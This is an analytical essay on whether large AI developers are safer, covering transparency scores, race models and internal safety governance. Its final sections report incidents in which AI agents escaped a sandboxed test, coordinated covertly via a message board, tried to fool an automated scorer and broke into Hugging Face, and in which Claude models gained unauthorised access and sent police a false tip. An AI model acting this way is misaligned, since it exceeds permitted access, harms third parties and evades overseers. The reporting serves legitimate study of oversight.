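A second set of ratings, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives a different picture of company size. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about the data and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Many indicators concern matters such as energy use and the pay of data workers, so a low score doesn't mean that a company's models are dangerous.

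IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller, came next. The other large companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle. The bottom three, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, were also smaller companies and averaged 15.

Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for an excellent one. A company's type of customer seems to matter more than its size. The four companies that focus on selling to businesses, including both IBM and AI21 Labs, were much more open than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy.

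Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit their own reports, down from 74%. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers collected its information themselves. As with the safety index, companies that put more effort into replying scored considerably higher.

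Other changes were real losses of information. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fourth to second. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew very quickly in those two years, so growth alone can't explain why their rankings moved in opposite directions.

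### Incident counts

Another measure is the number of incidents, which reflects what went wrong rather than what companies publish. Large developers look worst by this measure, with OpenAI and Meta at the top of MIT's tracker, but the counts are not adjusted for how many people use each company's products.

The counts also depend on how well known a developer's products are. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on submitted reports. Journalists are more likely to write about a harmful chatbot if readers have heard of it, and a report is more likely to name ChatGPT than an obscure model that did the same thing.

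The database's editors influence the numbers too. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, after Atherton (2026) looked closely at local news about its election and then searched older coverage. In *AI Incident Roundup*, he warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or involved a particular company. A similar search through coverage of one developer could move it up the table even if its products hadn't changed.

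Blame can also fall on the wrong company. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton told the magazine that Meta is implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram. The scammers may have made their fake videos with another company's model, or with an open-weight model that nobody can trace. Small developers could be responsible for many of these cases without appearing in the rankings.

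Weighting incidents by severity would help, because a wrong answer about a bus timetable shouldn't count as much as a death, but even experts find severity hard to rate. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two reviewers separately rated the severity of ten incidents across ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten incidents, but ratings with such low agreement are a poor basis for fine comparisons between companies.

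*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how companies and authorities respond to incidents in the same database, found little sign that a high incident count brings more scrutiny. Incidents with an identifiable responsible party did not lead to better accountability, and many of those involving major technology companies drew few or no formal responses. The sample has the same biases as the tracker, so the finding applies only to reported incidents.

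### Safety measures that cost capability

Some safety measures barely affect any of these ratings. For example, a small developer could limit misuse of an open-weight model by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, and accept that the model will be worse at hacking.

This would be a significant sacrifice for a company that competes on capability. It would also hurt some honest customers, such as security teams that use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. But the method suits an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor what they do with it. They can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it knowledge it never had takes more work.

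A developer wouldn't need the budget of Google or OpenAI to do this. The protection would be limited, though, because a model can learn some of the same skills from ordinary programming material, and a customer who wants the other skills can look for a competitor that didn't remove the material that teaches them.

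## Whether fewer developers would race less

A developer that gives up some capability for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Having fewer competitors might reduce this pressure. The number of developers is separate from their size, but the two usually change together. When two developers merge, the market has one fewer and the merged company is larger than either was. Costs also tend to produce fewer, larger developers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that training a leading AI model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs very little. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost, which makes it hard for rivals to compete.

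Growth gives a developer money for safety work, while having fewer rivals changes how much it risks by taking the time to do that work.

Nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer developers, so most of the evidence comes from game-theory models, in which each developer chooses its best response to its rivals' actions. These models depend heavily on their assumptions, and some contradict each other.

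### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known model, which a journal published in 2016. Several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skipping precautions. The model uses four quantities:

- *n* is the number of developers.
- *c* is a developer's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners.
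- *s* is the level of safety a developer chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, meaning how much developers mind losing to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as they mind a disaster).

Each developer's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

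Suppose that all the developers know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, since its AI would succeed with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as:

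*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The chance of a disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*, so a disaster is more likely when the race is close.

If two developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, the gap between them is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40%. If a third developer enters with a capability of 0.8, the gap between the top two shrinks to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster doubles to 80%. If the newcomer's capability is only 0.3, the gap between the top two stays the same, and so does the chance of a disaster. A newcomer changes the risk only if it changes that gap, and it can lower the risk by taking a longer lead than the old leader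 had.

Armstrong and his co-authors also average over all the capabilities the developers might have. When *μ* is at least as large as *e*, the average chance of a disaster is:

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*)

The table applies this formula with enmity at 0.5.

| Developers | Chance of disaster if cutting corners matters a lot (*μ* = 1) | Chance of disaster if capability matters most (*μ* = 10) |
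|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 5% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% |
| 5 | 67% | 12% |
| 10 | 82% | 22% |

More developers make the race more dangerous in both columns, because the best two out of ten are likely to be closer together than the best two out of three. A third developer adds 11 percentage points of risk when cutting corners matters a lot, but only about two when capability matters most.

The race also leaves the developers worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and gives a formula for each developer's expected gain. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the expected gain is 0.44 each for two developers and 0.20 each for five. Two developers that both chose complete safety could expect 0.75 each. When the race is close, a leader can't choose complete safety alone, because the runner-up would overtake it.

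### Why it matters who merges

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most practical way to reduce the number of developers is to encourage them to merge. But their formula draws every developer's capability from the same range, however few developers there are. A real merger pools staff and computing power, so it can change the capability gap between the top two developers as well as the number of competitors.

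Suppose that three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, again with enmity at 0.5. The chance of a disaster is 40%. If the two weaker developers merge and reach 0.8 together, the leader has a closer rival and the chance rises to 80%. If the leader buys the runner-up instead, its lead over the remaining rival is at least 0.4, and the chance falls to 20% or less. In this model, then, a merger makes a disaster less likely only if it widens the leader's lead over its closest rival.

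That conclusion assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a developer far behind the leader is harmless. There are reasons to doubt this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A simple game can't show how a company's board would behave. But if developers that fall behind do take more risks, and their AI can also cause serious harm, one developer's long lead offers much less protection.

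### Dividing the same resources among more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to separating the number of developers from their size. In the paper's model, developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

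Even if the industry's total resources stay fixed, splitting them among more developers shifts a larger share towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe, which supports the case for fewer developers.

Whether larger AI developers are safer may depend on how many of them there are. Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI closer. Below a critical number of developers, they can expect to benefit from AGI, and more resources make it safer when it comes. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and more resources make it more dangerous. If the critical number were five, for example, doubling every developer's budget would lower the risk in a market of three and raise it in a market of eight.

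In the model, an additional developer isn't always harmful. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public project could improve matters in some circumstances. It would compete with private developers, but it would put safety ahead of speed and encourage them to be more careful.

### How much one competitor might matter

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much the number of developers could change the risk. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers compete for a commercial prize, and reaching the end of this period sooner improves a developer's odds of winning it. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any developer's AI would destroy the prospects of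 all of them, but each developer considers only the added risk to its own prospects when choosing how fast to go.

Each developer compares the benefit of one more month of delay with a minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. The benefit is the reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A developer accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least:

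*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earlier profits. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at about 7.5% and *π* at one half for three developers. Their hurdle is therefore 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 5% for two developers and 10.6% for four.

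If one rule made all the developers slow down equally, none would fall behind by waiting, and the hurdle would be only 0.25%. The formula gives the same figure for a single developer, which has no rivals.

| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
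| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the individual percentages, which are not forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

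The results also assume that adding a developer doesn't change the total hazard if everyone keeps the same pace. Gan also tried assuming that each new developer adds its own hazard. Each developer may then slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose with each addition from one developer to five.

Gan's figures also suggest a limit to what safety budgets can achieve. If each of the three developers raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, about the same as going from three developers to two. The chance would fall further if the developers didn't respond to the extra safety by racing faster, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%.

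A single careful developer achieves even less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about one developer's promise to slow down, because in their model rivals respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too.

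### Why two developers could be worse than three

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers, although Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In this model, developers choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a product stronger but raise the chance of catastrophe, which depends only on the least restricted product. A single developer would be careful, but two can be the most reckless number, and each further competitor then makes the outcome safer.

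The benefit from loosening restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. The full condition also includes how much the developers value winning, and two developers are the worst case only if even the most reckless of them values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. If it values winning more, three or more developers can be worse than two.

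Gan and Polborn disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how much of the danger one developer causes. In the main version of Gan's model, each developer is responsible for a smaller part of the danger as the number of developers grows, so it has less reason to hold back. In Polborn's, a developer that becomes the most reckless raises the danger for everyone by the full amount, however many rivals it has. Gan's assumption suits a danger made up of many separate accidents that could each become catastrophic, while Polborn's is more natural if there is an unknown limit that nobody can safely cross.

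If Polborn is right, a merger that reduced three developers to two could increase the danger, even though going from two to one would reduce it. The effect would also depend on which developer disappeared, because the most reckless developer's preferences determine the restrictions that all of them end up with. Closing a more careful developer would therefore leave the main source of danger in place.

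Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that developers release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, especially if their technologies are very similar. But competition can also make developers wait, because they may hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. If that effect is strong enough, competition leads to too few releases rather than reckless ones.

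### Two developers with a choice of speed

Even if only two developers remained, they might race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than the developers' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both developers' profits becomes possible only once the most capable AI exceeds what that knowledge can handle.

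A developer's profits grow with its own progress at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's progress at rate *β*. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and the two can't keep to a safe pace indefinitely.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

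When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the danger is 0.9. Both developers would do better at a safe pace, but only if both kept to it. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The same two developers could therefore behave safely or dangerously, depending on what each expects the other to do.

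In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on a race to deploy AI. Every competitor counts the loss, but it cancels out when each decides when to act. The results seem to depend on whether restraint can prevent the disaster. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stay safe by slowing down together, but a developer that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces much the same catastrophe whatever it does.

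### Whether developers should know more about their rivals

Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two developers in the case where capability matters most, again with enmity at 0.5, their formulas put the chance of a disaster at zero if neither developer knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to 0.75% if each knows only its own capability, and to 4.9% if each knows both. A developer that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race, but discovering a rival just behind it gives it a strong reason to cut.

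Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. They suppose that a developer's progress becomes visible only when it deploys its AI, after a delay of *L*. A developer that secretly raced during that time would gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival could react. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, the two developers can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough that neither would gain by cheating.

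In the older model, developers learn how strong the others are before making their only choice, so they know how close the race is. In the newer one, they keep learning during the race and can respond if a rival breaks a mutual slowdown. Publishing a ranking of developers by capability could therefore increase the danger, while letting them verify each other's pace could reduce it.

Even information about competitors' strength can make some races safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that competitors may discover they are far apart and compete less. In their model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The AI market doesn't look like that so far, since OpenAI remains a very large business even though Anthropic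 earns more. But how developers race depends on what they believe, and they may still believe that the first to build much more powerful AI will win everything.

Internal deployment creates the kind of delay that Fudenberg and Koh describe. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten it by tracking a developer's internal progress. Gan considers a more extreme form of openness, in which all developers publish their capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some research private, and rivals abroad could use whatever they published.

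### Fewer developers with more money

Vipra and Korinek argue both sides. In favor of fewer developers, they argue that competition can lead developers to neglect safety research and release dangerous capabilities early, so a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be better than a frantic race. Such a monopoly would give society more time to understand and regulate AI, and a small number of developers may also be easier to monitor.

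But a market with few developers could move faster. Each would earn larger profits, which it could spend on more powerful AI. A dominant developer could also put pressure on the suppliers of chips and computing power and attract more of the best researchers. This faster progress could be more dangerous, because more capable AI can go wrong in more ways.

Large developers don't need monopoly profits to do this if, like Anthropic, they can raise enough money from investors. But investors expect large profits later, and having fewer competitors would raise those expectations. Anthropic might also have paid less for the computing power it rented at short notice if fewer rivals had been looking for chips.

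Most of the race models can't test this argument. Gan, for example, assumes that each developer's computing power grows at the same rate however many rivals it has, so a monopolist gets no extra computing power to go faster. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each developer more resources does bring AGI sooner, which gives some support to Vipra and Korinek's worry about speed. But when there are few developers, the extra resources also make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, so faster progress need not mean more danger.

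The argument for a monopoly also depends on the surviving developer being responsible, but a race may favor an irresponsible one. In Armstrong et al.'s model, when two developers are equally capable, the less careful one wins.

### When many services depend on one AI model

Having fewer developers creates a different danger even if none of them races. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of AI models already support services in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A single security weakness can therefore cause harm in several industries at once.

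Suppose an economy relies on one AI model with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If it relied equally on ten models with the same chance of failure, the average disruption would not change. Some model would fail in nearly one year out of ten instead of one in a hundred, but the failure would usually affect only a tenth of the economy rather than all of it at once, and customers might be able to switch to another model.

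This advantage of having ten models depends on the models failing independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed AI systems seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. If one trick works against all ten, having ten developers offers little protection against it. Having more developers helps most with failures specific to one company, such as a data centre outage, a bankruptcy or a bad update.

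Customers can't easily solve this problem on their own. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a study of British financial regulation, explains that each bank can make a reasonable choice of supplier without seeing how many other banks have made the same choice. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this kind of concentration as a way AI could threaten the whole financial system.

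Reducing the number of developers, for example through a merger, could therefore ease the pressure to release an AI model before it is ready, but it could also leave more hospitals and banks dependent on that model.

### Liability, reputation, regulators and fear

The race models leave out several reasons for developers to be careful, including liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Lawsuits over smaller failures could make cutting corners expensive long before a catastrophe. They would threaten a developer as rich as Anthropic more than a start-up with few assets, which could go bankrupt without paying most of what it owed. Liability might therefore make larger developers more careful even if the number of competitors stayed the same. It is less of a deterrent against the catastrophes in these models, because a developer destroyed by the disaster could not pay damages.

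Reputation could slow a race too. Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so a developer in it can't lose business by releasing something unreliable, as OpenAI might have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reputational pressure is weaker for dangers customers can't see.

A regulator could also change the race by enforcing limits that no developer would keep to alone. Fewer developers would be easier to monitor, but Vipra and Korinek warn that they would have more money at stake and more reason to lobby for weak rules.

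The models include only part of developers' fear of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a developer only its future profits. They note that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the harm to society. The heads of several leading developers do seem to care, since they have publicly supported slowing down. But fear may not stop a developer that expects a rival to build the same AI anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that developers in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

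## How responsibility for safety gets divided inside a large developer

Responsibility for safety can be fragmented in a company with thousands of staff. One team may notice a danger, another may have the power to stop the work, and a third may have to answer for the damage afterwards. The race models leave this out because they treat each developer as a single decision-maker that knows the risks and chooses how many to take.

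In a start-up of ten people, the engineer who sees a model misbehave may sit next to the founder, who can switch it off at once and will have to face the customers if it does harm. In a large developer, the warning has to pass through several people to reach someone with that authority. If each person has a 90% chance of understanding the warning and passing it on, it gets through three handovers 73% of the time and six handovers 53% of the time. The 90% figure is invented, but it shows how a company could lose nearly half its warnings even if its staff are careful. The company could avoid most of that loss by letting junior staff stop work themselves, so size makes fragmented responsibility more likely but not inevitable.

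### Knowledge divided by subject

Large developers can afford specialists, who can go deeper than a generalist could and usually work in separate groups. OpenAI has different research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, according to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026).

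Dangers that span several fields are harder to see for a company that divides safety work among specialist teams. A model might be too weak at biology to worry the biologists and too weak at hacking to worry the security experts, yet still help someone steal a laboratory's unpublished methods and then follow them. Each team could correctly report that the model was below the danger limit in its own field, and the company would release it without anyone having been careless.

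### Who can stop a release

In April 2023, Google formed Google DeepMind by merging DeepMind, the London laboratory it already owned, with Google Brain, its in-house AI research team. The merger put both teams under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but a release can still involve DeepMind's researchers, the managers of several Google products and Google's top executives.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell who at Google could halt a release independently of the top executives, and the institute recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. Google may have a clear rule that it hasn't published, so the finding is better evidence about how well outsiders can oversee Google than about what happens inside it.

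OpenAI's arrangements are easier to describe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Authority clearly rests with the company's leaders, who also have to meet commercial goals. They can override the advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

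Smaller companies don't necessarily do better. The institute found no clear governance structure at Z.ai, and nothing at xAI that linked breaching a danger limit to a decision about release. In a very small company, everyone may know that the founder decides, but nobody else can stop the founder from releasing a model.

### More activity than anyone can watch

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the company had missed because it overlooked some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to roughly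 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

If a person needed one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 8 million hours, or a year's work for some 4,000 people, three-quarters of Anthropic's staff. Even the 9.2 million would keep 77 people busy for a year. Anthropic can check this much activity only by using AI, so it has to rely on Claude to judge Claude's own behavior. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but not that it would catch a kind of misconduct nobody had thought to look for.

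A smaller developer would have far fewer transcripts to search, and perhaps no record of many of its tests. A large developer's volume of activity makes it harder to oversee only if automated review catches a smaller share of its problems than people would catch in a small company. There are no figures for that comparison. But Anthropic's first search seemed complete when it wasn't, and preparing to show the records to outsiders helped correct that impression.

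The same outside company had built all four tests involved in these incidents. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. When a developer buys tests from another company, that company's staff may also know about a fault without knowing what depends on it.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly changed who is responsible for its long-term safety work. Its Superalignment team lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, and a smaller group called Mission Alignment followed in September 2024. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI closed this group too in February 2026 and moved its six members into research and product teams.

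Its leader, Joshua Achiam, left the company that summer after nine years of safety research there. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems, left in July, and 苗 counts him as the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a former head of alignment who became vice-president for research and safety.

According to 苗, Chen told staff that OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them at much shorter intervals, which has made coordinating safety work a bigger problem than ever. This is an unusually direct admission from a senior manager, but Chen attributed the problem to speed rather than size. Speed and size can make each other's effects worse. Five teams form 10 pairs that may need to talk to each other, while 20 teams form 190. If the time between releases also halves, each pair has half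 as long to talk.

Accounts conflict over what happened next to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin's article repeated that report and the company's explanation that it was streamlining before selling shares to the public, and concluded that no single team now had the whole picture.

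OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," its spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, senior people handle separate subjects, and the accounts differ mainly over whether those people still form a team. Safety depends on whether anyone below Jain has the time and the duty to look for dangers that no single subject covers, which neither account settles. If Jain is the only person who sees everything, the arrangement depends heavily on how much one manager can read before a launch.

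Frequent reorganisation makes it harder for employees to know where to raise concerns, whatever the merits of each new structure. An employee who learned in 2025 whom to tell about a worrying result might have found a year later that the team no longer existed or that its leader had left. Small companies also lose people, but they have fewer reporting lines to change.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

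In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it gives customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents found they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages, and used flaws in the same server to reach the internet.

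Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they mainly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

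OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The table follows the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Probed the research network | Responders traced this to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
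| July 5–6 | Had overloaded the server and taken control of it | Staff repaired the server; the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| July 7–8 | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | Staff had restarted the security tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led staff to stop the test and discover the link to Hugging Face |

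OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what was happening. By then Hugging Face, a far smaller company, had detected the attack and announced it publicly. Hugging Face could detect the attack more easily because it was the victim, but OpenAI's greater resources didn't help it notice first.

This is a fairly clear case of fragmentation. People who had seen the message board in May did not run the response in July, and the leaders who did run it were unaware of the board, even though responders had identified it on June 27. These leaders treated the problem as a compromised server and fixed the flaws they knew about, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. Nobody in charge seems to have asked why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its categories of safety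 and security incidents, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams.

The developer's size contributed in two ways. It was running more agents than a small developer could have paid for, and those on the message board were only a few per cent of them. It also had more than one research team. In a company with only one, the engineer who saw the message board in May would have been more likely to hear about the broken server in July.

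Other causes had little to do with size. The staff who advised against stopping the test on June 27 knew about the message board, so at that point they misjudged the situation, as an on-call engineer at a start-up could have done. The agents also used previously unknown flaws in software from another company, JFrog, and other customers could have been running the same software.

The test encouraged cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. If agents had been able to report a task as impossible and stop, they would have had less reason to look for help elsewhere.

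OpenAI already had the technology to catch the agents, a system that monitors the reasoning models write down as they work. It used this system on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident. Still, the problem was which work the company had chosen to monitor, and a bigger safety budget would not necessarily have changed that choice.

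OpenAI's size helped it respond. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, gave the outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, and paused some of its most advanced training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company's size made both delays easier to bear.

There is less independent evidence about the people than about the agents. Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13 and did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or whether its account was accurate. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who knew what in May and June. Its account is credible in outline because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw the first warning or explain where that warning went.

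On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company has promised clearer rules about who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic had a quieter failure the same month. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for witnesses. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached an investigator.

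Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip as one of four kinds of conduct. Models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

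The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. Most of the delay was in detecting the tip, which was a failure of internal oversight.

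Scale had a good deal to do with those 72 days. A program chose the pages and a model chose the tasks, so no employee decided to contact the police and nobody expected a result from that page. In a search published on September 9, Anthropic looked for break-ins in 481 million transcripts. Submitting a form on a public website isn't a break-in, so the search might have missed the tip even if it included the transcript.

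The mistake that allowed the tip was much simpler. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to its report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A two-person team could have left out the same rule. It could also have run the same experiment, because Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and is sold to the public.

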